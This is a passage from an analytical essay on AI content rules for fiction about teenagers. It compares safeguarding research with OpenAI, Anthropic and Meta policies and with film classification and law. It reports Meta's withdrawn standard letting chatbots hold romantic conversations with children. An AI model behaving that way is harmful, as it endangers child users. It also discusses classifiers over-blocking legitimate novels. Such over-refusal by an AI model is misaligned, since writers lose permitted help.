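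The practitioners' own ratings of AIM3 were much more positive than these numbers. Of the 56, 95% rated it good or excellent for helping them make evidence-based decisions, and three-quarters did so for improving their confidence. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the contrast. As in Cornwall, people felt surer of their judgement than the evidence about their grades justified.

The Norwegian study covers the right ages but only the harmful end of the scale. It doesn't show whether the same practitioners would agree on whether a 15-year-old's jealousy is ordinary or a cause for concern. Only 56 of the 255 people who attended the training took part, and they may not be typical of the rest.

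### What research on younger children adds

*"Normal" and "inappropriate" childhood sexual behaviours* (Vosmer, Hackett and Callanan, 2009) suggests that professionals agree more about which behaviours are wrong in children under 10 than about which are acceptable. The study questioned 24 UK professionals in three rounds using the Delphi method, which lets panel members reconsider their views after seeing the group's earlier answers.

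The panel largely agreed that adults should not call children "sex offenders" or "abusers", and that behaviour involving force, or resembling adult sexual behaviour, was concerning. It reached a high level of consensus on only a couple of items about acceptable behaviour. Members disagreed about various other behaviours and could not agree on terminology. They also said that their values and their professional and personal experiences influenced their answers to some extent.

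Delphi studies measure support for general statements, and their repeated rounds encourage opinions to converge. Two people who agree that force is concerning may still disagree about whether a particular child used it. The panel was also small and considered much younger children, so Vosmer and colleagues draw no firm conclusions. Still, personal values plausibly matter at least as much with teenagers, since adults differ widely about when young people should date and what they should be allowed to do.

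Another study tested expert judgement against known facts, which researchers can rarely do. In the Amsterdam sexual abuse case, a man who worked in day care and as a babysitter abused dozens of very young children. *Physical symptoms in very young children assessed for sexual abuse* (Vrolijk-Bosschaart, Brilleslijper-Kater and colleagues, 2017) asked five experts to independently score summaries of 125 children's cases from 1 (not worrisome) to 4 (very worrisome). A confession or other police evidence had confirmed abuse in 54 of the cases, but the researchers left this out of the summaries.

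A case counted as a consensus only if all five experts chose 1 or 2, or all five chose 3 or 4. Otherwise it went to a group discussion. This rule is strict enough that if each expert independently had a 90% chance of choosing the higher pair of scores, all five would land on the same side in only about 59% of cases. "Consensus" here is therefore not comparable with consensus as Vosmer and colleagues use the word, or with a kappa or an ICC.

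In a companion paper, *Psychosocial symptoms in very young children assessed for sexual abuse* (2017), the same team reports that about half of the confirmed victims of severe abuse showed no psychosocial problems. The symptoms followed no clear pattern, and the experts had difficulty identifying the victims. In such cases, five experts could agree that nothing looked worrying and all be wrong. The team recommends that specialists from several disciplines assess a child over time.

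The children's median age was about three, and the experts were looking for signs of abuse by an adult, not grading the children's own sexual behaviour. The study is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof, but almost none of it applies to teenagers who are dating.

### The gap at 13 to 17

A brief search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no study of how far professionals agree about typical sexual or romantic behaviour at ages 13 to 17. One may exist elsewhere, as much safeguarding research appears in social work and education journals. Studies of this age group tend to focus on harmful behaviour. The Norwegian practitioners scored only harmful cases, and *Exploring Consensus in Practice with Youth Who Are Sexually Abusive*, an earlier Delphi study by Hackett, Masson and Phillips (2006), covered work with young people who had abused others.

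A more detailed tool would not necessarily produce more agreement. The extra layers of the Layered Continuum could make adults' grades more consistent, or they could give adults more to disagree about. AIM3 has 25 factors, and its users still scored sexual behaviour inconsistently.

Professionals seem to agree best about force, which any sensible rule would treat as serious anyway. A developer writing rules for a model is more likely to need help with the boundary between green and amber, where a possessive text message might be a clumsy sign of affection or the start of controlling behaviour. Agreement on that boundary has not been well measured for teenagers, and the limited evidence on younger children suggests that it may be weak. The Youth Justice Board for England and Wales (YJB) called in 2026 for more research and evaluation on harmful sexual behaviour.

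### When the police record a crime

Police data show that the law and the frameworks also disagree. Hackett's 2025 lecture *Have we gone too far in our responses to harmful sexual behaviour* presented 511 reports of sexual crime involving children under 18, collected over 12 months. The child reported for the crime was between 13 and 17 in 361 reports (71%) and four or younger in eight.

Hackett identified 84 cases with no evidence that reciprocity or consent was missing or that anyone had misused power. Many involved sexual activity under the age of consent. These features point towards the normal end of the 2010 continuum, but in their records the police almost always used words such as "offence" or "abusive behaviour", even when they took no further action.

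The slides don't give the total that the 84 cases are part of. If it is all 511 reports, the cases make up about 16%. They come from police records, which may leave out a threat or a difference in power because nobody asked about it. The slides don't mention a second reader grading the same records independently. The 84 cases are good evidence that some reports involved no visible sign of abuse, but they don't show how many relationships were free of it.

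The *National Analysis of Police Recorded CSAE Crimes Report 2023*, from the national police programme VKPP in England and Wales, describes sexual offences by children as ranging from the "experimental" to rape, and says the response must reflect the difference. The University of Surrey's *Policing harmful sexual behaviour among young people in schools* (2024) argues that legislation designed before smartphones, and mainly with adult offenders in mind, is poorly suited to distinguishing image sharing between young people from abuse and harassment.

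A police report is therefore a poor substitute for a professional grade. Anyone who tested the frameworks by checking whether "red" behaviour led to a police report would count some consensual relationships as harmful and miss any abuse that nobody reported.

### The peer group and the school

Some researchers would object to the grades even if professionals agreed on them, because a grade describes one child's behaviour when much of the problem may lie in the peer group or the school. *From behaviours to interactions* (2025) draws on qualitative research in southeast England with educators, police, children's services staff and young people. Many participants explained sexual harm through a child's personal history or family. The study also found that people treated girls' harmful experiences as normal and played down harm to boys. It argues that the word "behaviour" in "harmful sexual behaviour"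 encourages people to focus narrowly on individuals rather than on relationships, institutions and culture.

This criticism affects the grades as well as the explanations. Suppose the boys in one year group rank the girls by their looks in a group chat, and the girls have learned to laugh it off. On Hackett's 2010 continuum, acceptance by the peer group points to the "inappropriate" level. Two teachers who each see one boy's message, note that his friends think it normal and find no girl visibly upset might well both choose that level. Their agreement would come partly from the culture that caused the problem, and speaking quietly to one boy would not stop the group chat.

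Defenders of the continuum accept much of this, but they find fault with how services respond rather than with the continuum itself. Cairns and colleagues say the continuum supports proportionate responses that take context into account, and they criticise approaches that separate behaviour from a child's development and social surroundings. In *The pickle in the jar & other stories*, Cairns (2025) draws on the everyday experiences of boys aged 13 to 18 to criticise the neglect of social and physical surroundings in research and practice. Hackett argued in the 2025 lecture that systems still concentrate on "fixing" the individual when a child's behaviour may reflect group influence or cultural norms.

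The defence is only partly convincing. In the table of responses Hackett presented, changing the system or context appears at only one of the five levels, the problematic one. Most of the other entries concern supervision, boundaries, support for parents or protection from a particular child. Australian practitioners use a broader definition, quoted by Paton and Bromfield, that covers behaviour outside what is "developmentally, socially, and culturally expected". Adults who use it are prompted to think about the setting, but it offers little protection when the local culture is the problem.

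The critics' case is stronger against using a grade as an explanation or a complete plan than against using one for triage. Stopping the group chat is a job for the whole school, but the teacher who finds it still has to decide whether one of the girls needs protection that afternoon. Looking for threats, pressure and differences in power will help with that decision.

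## What AI developers' rules say about characters under 18

People already ask AI models for stories about teenagers, so developers can't wait for professionals to agree on the boundary between green and amber. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a prohibition that doesn't use grades. Meta used grades in an internal standard, but withdrew part of it after journalists asked questions.

### OpenAI's only absolute prohibition

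In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI divides the content its models should not freely produce into three categories. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is allowed in some contexts, including scientific, historical and artistic ones. Restricted content, such as detailed instructions for making weapons, has no such exceptions, although a model may translate or summarise text the user supplies. Prohibited content is never allowed, and this category contains only sexual content involving minors. OpenAI says it keeps the category this small to maximise users' freedom.

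The model must refuse any request for sexual content involving a minor, real or fictional. It must also not introduce such content unasked, elaborate on it, endorse it, justify it or suggest other ways to find it. The ban on elaborating matters for fiction because users and models often write stories together. If the user takes a scene about teenagers in a sexual direction, the model can't continue it, even though the user started it. A novelist might get help with a sexual scene between adults under the artistic exception, but that exception doesn't cover a 17-year-old character.

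OpenAI allows educational discussion, including sex education, and what it calls "personal harm anecdotes", which can refer to rape or abuse. Both must be non-graphic, and the model must keep a factual tone. A teenager can therefore ask what consent means, and a survivor can describe what happened to her without the model ending the conversation.

In the rule's one worked example, a user asks for a sexual story about a school pupil and a teacher. The model refuses, then offers a related story, without sexual detail, about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. The rule therefore does not forbid the subject itself, so a model should also be able to write the novelist's chapter in which a girl discloses abuse to her teacher.

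The example allows more fiction than the exceptions do. A novel is neither a lesson nor a personal anecdote, and few novelists want a factual tone throughout, so a strict reader could conclude that no exception covers fiction about abuse and that the model must refuse it. The more sensible reading is that a story without sexual detail isn't sexual content, so it doesn't need an exception. OpenAI could prevent the misunderstanding by stating this explicitly.

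The *Model Spec* also has an example about erotica with adult characters. In both examples, the model declines to write what the user asked for and offers something else. With adult characters, the alternative is a milder version of the same scene that keeps the sexual tension but removes the explicit detail, whereas with minors it is a different story, about the consequences. A model trained to treat the two refusals as the same technique would learn to tone down a sexual scene about minors, and the result would still be sexual content.

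The rule does not mention romance, friendship or growing up, so the document's general defaults apply. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and never to refuse unless the rules require it. Under these defaults, a model should write a story about a crush at a school dance if a user asks for one.

The company's rules for users are worded more broadly. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits sexualising anyone under 18 and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". It also treats fictional stories as violations if they put minors in "sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations". OpenAI presumably doesn't mean novels about abused children, since it is describing people who try to coax sexualised material out of the model. But the phrase literally covers almost any such novel, including the story that the *Model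 Spec* offers to write. A classifier trained on the literal phrase could therefore flag the disclosure chapter, and OpenAI bans accounts for this kind of violation. Its experts review flagged conversations, so they could catch the mistake.

The two later revisions of the *Model Spec* added guidance on teenage users, which doesn't help a model working with an adult novelist on a teenage character. In the release notes for both revisions, OpenAI mentions no change to the prohibition on sexual content involving minors, though each time it also refers to small edits it doesn't list.

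### Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Most of its changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*.

Anthropic's section on children's safety has six clauses. The first four cover child sexual abuse material and other sexually exploitative content, trafficking and sextortion, grooming, and help with any form of child abuse, including advice on concealing it. The last two explicitly mention roleplay or fiction. One prohibits promoting or facilitating paedophilic relationships, "including via roleplay with the model", and the other prohibits fetishising or sexualising minors, including in fictional settings or roleplay.

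Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction". A 17-year-old character is therefore a minor wherever the story is set. This is stricter than many countries' laws, but it is much easier to apply to fiction, because a model doesn't have to work out which country a story is set in, what the law there was in 1950, or what the age of consent might be in an invented kingdom.

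OpenAI prohibits a type of content and then makes exceptions, while Anthropic prohibits certain ways of treating the subject, such as promoting, facilitating or sexualising. Anthropic's child safety section has no exception for education or survivors' accounts, but it may not need one, because neither a lesson about consent nor a plain account of abuse sexualises anybody.

Sexualising a person means presenting them as an object of sexual interest, whether or not the text describes a sexual act. The word therefore applies to how a text treats a character, which is what a model has to judge. The term "sexual content" is easier to misapply, because a hasty reader may conclude that a chapter is sexual because it concerns sexual abuse.

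Anthropic also bans sexually explicit content, including sex acts, fetishes and erotic chats, even when the characters are adults. The clause on sexualising minors must therefore rule out some text that isn't explicit, or it would add very little. So a developer can't use explicitness as the test for whether a text sexualises a minor, and the policy doesn't provide another test.

Anthropic's ban on grooming covers generating content designed to impersonate a minor, a clause that could catch innocent fiction if applied mechanically. A novel narrated by a 15-year-old is written in a minor's voice, but it deceives nobody, and the context makes clear that the clause is about deception. A human reader will recognize this, but a classifier trained to detect adults writing as children may still flag the novel. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated safeguards can block some outputs, and says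 that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This should reassure novelists worried about their accounts, but a block would still prevent them from generating the chapter.

### Meta's graded standard

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

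The part about children allowed a chatbot to have romantic conversations with a child and make some remarks about a child's attractiveness, but not to describe sexual acts to a child in roleplay. It also ruled out replies that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The document added that an acceptable reply was not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the passages were wrong and conflicted with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualising children. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

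At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In September, Business Insider reported on replacement guidelines that contractors were using. These prohibited romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, but still allowed the chatbot to discuss child abuse as a subject. The rules now depended on who was taking part rather than on how romantic the roleplay was. The bans don't settle how a chatbot should write a third-person story about two teenagers who like each other.

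The withdrawn passages concerned a chatbot's conduct towards children using it, which is a more direct danger than a badly written story. But the way Meta wrote the rule would also have caused problems if applied to fictional characters.

Adults use safeguarding grades to decide how to respond to the children involved. Meta's standard instead used grades to decide which replies were acceptable, so it permitted replies that sexualised a child to a lesser degree. Any standard that grades replies this way will permit some sexualisation of children unless it sets the limit at none.

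The line at 13 made this worse. If a rule forbids a certain treatment of children under 13 and doesn't mention older ones, a contractor will reasonably infer that 14-year-olds can be treated differently. The drafters may only have wanted extra protection for the youngest. English consent law and Instagram's minimum age for an account also use 13, but neither is a reason to let a model sexualise older children.

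A graded rule also leaves little room for error. Models don't follow rules exactly, and contractors make mistakes when they label examples. Even the experienced Norwegian practitioners, who had detailed case descriptions, agreed poorly about sexual behaviour. Contractors would probably do no better at distinguishing degrees of sexualisation in a short reply. If the rule allows mild sexualisation, a small mistake can produce something worse, whereas if a model is meant to write an ordinary story about a first crush, the result is more likely to be a dull scene or an unnecessary refusal.

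Meta's mistake was only to put the threshold in the wrong place, since a scale does no harm if every degree of sexualisation is unacceptable. Such a scale no longer decides what the model may write, but it could still help the developer decide what to do about a request. OpenAI reports users who try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A clumsy sentence in a school story would not warrant the same response. Using severity to choose a response is also much closer to what the safeguarding frameworks do.

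An exclusion can also fail. By Stone's account, Meta's policies already prohibited sexualising children when its staff approved the passages. The staff and contractors who trained the chatbots needed to know how the policy applied to particular replies, but the guidance in the working document contradicted it. When a developer leaves an important word undefined, someone working from the policy has to define it, and may not notice how much depends on the definition.

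### What the rules leave undefined

OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude sexual treatment of minors from fiction, and neither publishes a definition of where it begins.

| Term or subject | OpenAI's prohibition in the *Model Spec* | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No age in the rule itself, though OpenAI's rules for users say under 18 | Anyone under 18, in any jurisdiction |
| Fiction | Covered | Covered, as is roleplay |
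| "Sexual" | Not defined | Not defined, though the ban on explicit content gives examples |
| "Sexualise" | Not used | Used but not defined |
| Ordinary romance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Puberty | Not mentioned, though some of it would come under sex education | Not mentioned |

A young adult novel might end with a first kiss between two 15-year-olds. Most readers would call the kiss romantic, and under OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions, a model should probably write it. But a cautious person labelling training examples could call any kiss sexual without contradicting either rule, and could even cite the Department for Education's guidance on unwanted kisses. If half the labellers call the kiss sexual, the model will learn to write it sometimes and refuse at other times.

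OpenAI's rule is less clear about puberty than Anthropic's. Because OpenAI makes an exception for sex education, a reader may infer that information about puberty is sexual content allowed only by that exception. A comic scene in which a boy's voice breaks during the school play isn't educational, so the same reader might conclude that the model must refuse it. OpenAI is unlikely to want that result. Anthropic's wording avoids the problem because the scene doesn't present the boy as an object of sexual interest.

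The word "sexualise" is also ambiguous, because a rule against sexualising minors in fiction could refer to what the characters do or to what the text does. Suppose a novelist writes about boys who rank the girls in their year by looks in a group chat. The boys sexualise the girls, and the novel may exist to show how much harm this does. A model following the first reading couldn't help with the novel at all, while one following the second could help as long as the prose doesn't encourage the reader to share the boys' view of the girls. Anthropic surely intends the second reading but doesn't say so.

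The developers may well have more detailed definitions that they don't publish. OpenAI says the *Model Spec* doesn't contain every internal policy distinction and uses a small number of examples to show how a principle applies. Developers also have a good reason for secrecy about child safety, because a precise public boundary could help people who want to get as close to it as possible. OpenAI restricts the details of its detection systems to trained experts.

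OpenAI also gives a good reason for publishing rules, which is that people can't tell whether a refusal is a mistake unless they know what the developer intended. OpenAI says its examples often use hard requests near an important boundary, but the example for this prohibition is a direct request for a sexual story about a minor, which any reader of the rule could classify without help. An example about a kiss, or about a girl's embarrassment at buying her first bra, would help labellers and novelists much more.

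Meta's withdrawn passages were more specific about children and romance than either published rule, and much worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from dividing sexual content into finer degrees than from describing what falls outside it: first crushes, break-ups, changing bodies, jealousy, and the aftermath of abuse told without sexual detail. The argument for secrecy is also weak here, because a public statement that a model may write about a 14-year-old's unrequited crush would not help someone who wants sexual content about minors.

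## Why normal behaviour is not the same as acceptable depiction

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid sexual content about minors but say little about the ordinary teenage life that remains. Professionals have already sorted adolescent behaviour into levels, so a developer could try to fill the gap by letting a model depict whatever they grade green. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. Safeguarding frameworks identify which sexual and romantic behaviour is normal for adolescents.
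2. Fiction may show what is normal.
3. A model may therefore depict any behaviour that professionals would grade green.

The first premise is good enough for this purpose. Professionals disagree about some cases, and the evidence on what is typical at 15 is thin, but few would dispute that crushes, dating and some sexual activity between older teenagers are normal. But a green grade means roughly that no child involved needs protecting. When behaviour is green, the NSPCC tells adults to answer questions, involve parents and remind young people that they can call a confidential helpline. The grade was never meant as a judgement on how someone might write about these children.

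The argument goes wrong in its second premise, because "show" has two meanings. A story can show that something happened, or show it happening in detail. Shakespeare leaves Romeo and Juliet's wedding night offstage and brings the couple back at dawn, disagreeing about whether they heard a lark or a nightingale. A novel about teenage pregnancy might open with a girl trying to tell her mother. In both, the reader knows that two young people had sex, and the plot depends on it, but the text gives no sexual detail.

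The premise is true in the first sense of "show" but false in the second, at least for sexual behaviour. Fiction about adolescence would be very odd without showing in the first sense. But the conclusion needs the second, because "may depict" without any limit includes depicting in detail. The argument seems valid only because "show" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

Even among adults, normal behaviour isn't always acceptable to depict in detail. Patients undress for doctors every day, but that doesn't entitle a passer-by to publish a photograph. Someone who thinks that normal behaviour is acceptable to depict could reply that the photograph is wrong because it invades a real patient's privacy, whereas fictional teenagers have no privacy to invade. This is a fair reply, so the objection to sexual detail about fictional minors has to rest instead on what the text offers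 its readers and what it may encourage.

How much harm such material causes is disputed. The British government justifies its newest pornography offences partly by arguing that some material risks normalising child sexual abuse. In 2002, the US Supreme Court found the link between computer-generated images and actual abuse "contingent and indirect". The dispute matters a great deal when a state wants to imprison someone, but less when a developer is deciding what its own product will write, because a company can decline to produce sexual material about children without proving that a particular paragraph would lead to a crime.

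### Two cases that break the ordering

Grades could work as limits on fiction only if depictions became less acceptable as the grade rose. A developer could then choose a cut-off, perhaps between green and amber, and let the model write about everything below it. Two cases show that no cut-off works.

Professionals using a traffic-light framework may grade consensual sex between two 15-year-olds green, but a sexual depiction of it is prohibited. Childhood abuse is graded red, but a novel about a survivor may address it without sexual detail, as many good novels do. An AI rule therefore can't use a cut-off on these grades to decide what may be depicted, because any cut-off that permits the survivor's story also permits sexual content about the 15-year-olds.

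| Behaviour | Told without sexual detail or sexualisation | Told with either |
|---|---|---|
| Green, such as a relationship between two 15-year-olds | Acceptable | Prohibited |
| Red, such as abuse by an older boy | Acceptable | Prohibited |

The two rows of the table are identical, so the grade doesn't affect the answer. Requiring both a green grade and a discreet treatment would exclude sexual content about the 15-year-olds, but it would still block the survivor's novel. If the developer drops the grade requirement to allow the novel, only the treatment requirement is left.

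A grade can still affect how a story should handle its subject. A novel that presents threats as proof of love may be flawed even if it contains no sexual detail. The concern there is what the story suggests to its readers, and a model could get that wrong without breaking the prohibition.

### What sexualisation means

A text sexualises a minor when it presents that character to the reader as an object of sexual interest, whether or not it describes a sexual act. Specifying "to the reader" resolves the ambiguity in the published rules. For example, a novel about boys who rank girls by their looks sexualises the girls only if it is written to encourage the reader to do the same.

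The definition doesn't depend on the writer's motives. The law in England and Wales takes a similar approach to indecent photographs. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the photograph itself must be indecent, and the photographer's motive and the circumstances in which it was taken are irrelevant. A test that ignores motive suits an AI model, which usually can't check why someone wants a scene. If a sincere novelist asks for a passage that sexualises a child, the model should decline, as it would for anyone else.

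A ban on sexualisation alone, though, would leave a gap. A writer might describe the abuse of a child explicitly to horrify the reader. Such a passage may not present the child as desirable, but it would still be sexual content about a minor. A rule therefore needs to exclude both explicit sexual detail, whatever its tone, and prose that treats a child as a sexual object, even if it describes no sexual act.

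Romance can stay within both limits because its subject is what the characters feel. A 15-year-old might rewrite a text message six times, or become convinced that everyone on the bus knows whom he likes. He can also find a classmate good-looking, since a crush without attraction would be hard to believe. A writer can report his attraction without inviting the reader to share it. The text starts to sexualise the classmate when the narration dwells on her body for the reader's benefit. A writer can describe a first kiss like any other important event, with the nerves beforehand and the walk home afterwards, provided the prose doesn't turn it into a sexual scene.

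During puberty, voices break, skin gets worse, and periods start at inconvenient times. A health leaflet can state these facts, and a novel can make them funny or miserable, because both are about what it is like to have a changing body. If a narrator instead treats a girl's development as something that makes her interesting to onlookers, the text sexualises her, even if every biological statement in it is correct. Vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to whether a depiction is acceptable. A classifier that flagged every mention of puberty would wrongly flag the leaflet, and one that looked only for explicit words would miss the narrator.

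Fiction can deal with most aspects of abuse without going near either limit, although cautious readers often see it as the most dangerous of these subjects. A survivor's story may be about who believed her, what the trial was like, why she can't sleep in her old room or how she eventually came to trust someone. The text has to establish that the abuse happened, but one sentence is enough for that. A story that leaves out the detail could still present the abuse as exciting, which would fail the second limit.

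Some passages will remain hard to classify, particularly where a teenage narrator describes somebody he likes. With the definition, two labellers who disagree know that the question is whether the passage invites the reader's sexual interest. If they instead asked "is this normal for his age?", both might say yes and still label the passage differently.

### How film classifiers judge a depiction

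Film classifiers have long had to judge how a work treats its subject. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), an independent regulator, gives films age ratings from U (for everyone) to 18 (adults only). Under the BBFC's *Guide to Sexual Violence*, most themes can in principle appear in a film rated 18, or in one rated lower if the treatment is suitable, but themes such as sexual violence are unlikely to suit the two lowest ratings, U and PG.

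A film's BBFC rating depends heavily on how detailed the depiction is. A 12A film may imply rape but not show it, and verbal references must not be graphic. Children under 12 can see a 12A film in the cinema only with an adult. At 15, characters may talk about sexual violence in more detail, but the film must not dwell on it. The BBFC allows discreet references to child sexual abuse at 12A and gives a higher rating if they are frequent or likely to disturb younger viewers.

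*The Color Purple*, a musical film based on Alice Walker's 1982 novel, is close to the survivor's novel in the second counterexample. Its heroine, Celie, was abused by her father as a child and later builds a life of her own. Any safeguarding framework would put this abuse at the top of its scale. The BBFC nevertheless rated the film 12A because the references lacked detail, the film clearly criticised the abusers, and the story and songs were ultimately uplifting.

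*Sound of Freedom*, about a former agent who rescues trafficked children, was also visually discreet, and its distributor also wanted a 12A, but the BBFC rated it 15. References to abuse ran through the whole film, its tone was bleak, and young viewers could imagine the threat happening to them. Both films deal with child sexual abuse without showing it in detail, so their ratings differ because of frequency, tone and the likely effect on the audience.

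Whether a depiction is acceptable also depends on its perspective. *Tár* follows a conductor who uses her position to groom younger women, and the audience begins by admiring her. Most of the abuse happens off-screen, but the BBFC rated the film 15, partly because younger viewers might be confused by a portrayal that doesn't plainly condemn her from the start. It rated *The Last Duel* 18, partly because the film invites viewers to sympathise with the attacker. The women in both films are adults, but perspective also separates a novel that depicts boys objectifying girls from one that itself objectifies them.

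Safeguarding professionals consider whether a child consented, whether another child had more power and whether the behaviour is typical for the age. A film classifier considers how much the audience sees, for how long, from whose point of view and in what tone, none of which appears in Hackett's continuum. A model can check its own draft for features like these because everything it needs is in the text.

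However, a developer couldn't simply adopt the BBFC's ratings. A rating determines who may watch a film, so a stronger treatment can go to an older audience. The prohibition on sexual content about minors applies whatever the audience's age, and a scale of permitted degrees would repeat the mistake in Meta's withdrawn standard. The BBFC itself allows scenes of child sexual abuse at 15 and 18 only if they don't breach the Protection of Children Act 1978, which deals with indecent photographs of children.

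The BBFC's preference for clear condemnation is also specific to young audiences. A novelist writing for adults may want an abuser who is charming for the first hundred pages, as many real abusers are, and a model can help write him without adding a moral to each chapter. Sexual detail about a child is unacceptable however strongly the text condemns the abuse.

### What criminal law covers

Criminal law also often judges depictions separately from conduct. Two 17-year-olds in England may have a lawful sexual relationship, but indecent photographs of either of them are generally illegal because the law on such photographs protects everyone under 18. The CPS describes a defence for a defendant who is the young person's spouse or civil partner, but even that requires the young person's consent to the photograph.

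The newest English offences also separate conduct from depiction. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that since 6 November 2026 it has been a crime to possess or publish certain realistic pornographic images in which someone appears to be, or pretends to be, under 16. Possessing or publishing such an image can be an offence even if everyone involved in making it was a consenting adult and the conduct was lawful. There are defences, including one for people who took part in the act and meet other conditions.

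Most laws of this kind concern pictures, so a developer whose model writes stories also needs to know whether those laws cover text about fictional people.

| Place | Law | Text about invented minors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal law on obscene depictions of minors (section 1466A) | Not covered, as it applies to visual depictions |
| United States | General federal obscenity law | Covered if obscene |
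| England and Wales | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | Not covered, as it applies to images |
| England and Wales | Obscene Publications Act 1959 | Covered if obscene and published |
| Canada | Criminal Code, section 163.1 | Covered, with conditions |
| New South Wales, Australia | Child abuse material offences | Covered, with conditions |

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a 1996 law that banned "virtual child pornography", images that appeared to show real children but didn't. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, the Court did so because such images were neither obscene nor actual child pornography as earlier decisions had defined them.

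Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion is poor support for a rule that would allow fiction to show normal behaviour regardless of how it is presented. A supporter of the direct argument might quote his statement that teenage sexual activity is part of modern life and "has been a theme in art and literature throughout the ages". Education Week (2002) reported that he named *American Beauty*, *Traffic* and a 1996 film of *Romeo and Juliet* as works that explored themes within the law's reach. But one of the Court's objections was that the law applied to any depiction of sexually explicit activity "no matter how it is presented", in the words of the US Supreme Court syllabus, the official summary of the decision.

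The decision also left obscenity law in place. American courts call a work obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy sexual) interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Federal penalties are generally harsher when obscenity involves minors, according to the US Department of Justice. Section 1466A covers obscene visual depictions, including drawings and cartoons, and prosecutors don't have to show that the minor exists. Defendants still contest this section. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review a conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon of no real person.

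In the United States, written stories come under the general obscenity laws. Harris (2009), in *Congress Can Ban Receipt of Obscene Pornographic Text, Drawings Online*, describes how a federal appeals court upheld a conviction that covered emails about fictional minors as well as drawings. In a later case, a man who had run a website with more than 25,000 erotic stories faced charges that included transporting obscene matter online. The Fifth Circuit (2022), another appeals court, affirmed the judgment in part and reversed it in part. His lawyer, Haygood (2023), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describes the stories in the case as text-only and reports that the appeals judges thought the trial court had been wrong to exclude the defence's only expert witness. A prosecutor still has to prove that a text is obscene, and the parties can argue at length about its value.

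In England and Wales, *Coroners and Justice Act 2009, Section 62* (2009) makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The offence covers non-photographic images such as cartoons and drawings, but not short stories, whatever they contain. To be prohibited, an image must be pornographic, include certain sexual content that the section lists, and be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* (2009) explain that an image is pornographic if it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal.

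Parliament's recent law on AI is also limited to images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool, including a program or an online service, for generating child sexual abuse images. Its definition of the material doesn't include text. The section was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent.

Text can still be illegal under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which covers "matter to be read". An article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The CPS's *Obscene Publications* adds that publication to one other person is enough, and that a court has applied the Act to an internet conversation. A defendant can argue that the publication was for the public good, for instance in the interests of literature.

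CPS guidance gives the direct argument some support, but not where children are involved. Under the guidance, sexual content about criminal conduct is likely to be obscene, while content about lawful conduct is unlikely to be if the audience is adult. For sexual activity involving children, however, the threshold is 18, not the age of consent, so a depiction of two 17-year-olds in a lawful relationship gets no benefit from the relationship being lawful.

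Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers writing that advocates or counsels illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, and writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the "person" in the definition may be imaginary. It also created an exception for works that people make by themselves and keep strictly for their own use. The law provides a defence for material that has a legitimate purpose related to art, education or certain other fields and poses no undue risk of harm to people under 18.

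A Quebec case shows that such a law can lead to charges over a book like the survivor's novel. Prosecutors charged the novelist Yvan Godbout over a horror retelling of *Hansel and Gretel* that included a passage about a father abusing his daughter. The book didn't endorse the abuse, but Godbout was arrested and tried before a judge acquitted him in 2020 and ruled parts of the law unconstitutional.

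The Canadian definition of written material depends partly on whether the conduct described would be a crime. An AI developer that borrowed this element would again be basing what the model may write on what the characters may lawfully do. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by prohibiting sexual content about all minors.

The most recent prosecution of a novelist was in Sydney, Australia. Lauren Mastrosa released a novel online in March 2025 under a pen name. The book gave its main character's age as 18 but had her act as a very young child in a sexual relationship with an older man. In February 2026 a magistrate found Mastrosa guilty of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material. AAP's *Christian erotic author wrote child abuse fiction* quotes the magistrate's finding that the book "sexually objectifies children". That wording is very close to the definition of sexualisation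 above, and the magistrate applied it to a novel about fictional characters.

In April, Mastrosa received an 18-month community corrections order, which she serves outside prison. As 1News' *Sydney ex-charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction* (2026) reports, her barrister argued that she had set out to write an erotic book and had made a mistake, and that the books had since been destroyed. The court still convicted her, though only a handful of advance readers had seen the book. New South Wales law covers material that describes someone who "is, appears to be or is implied to be" a child, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances, including its literary merit. A stated age of 18 doesn't settle the matter if the text presents the character as a child.

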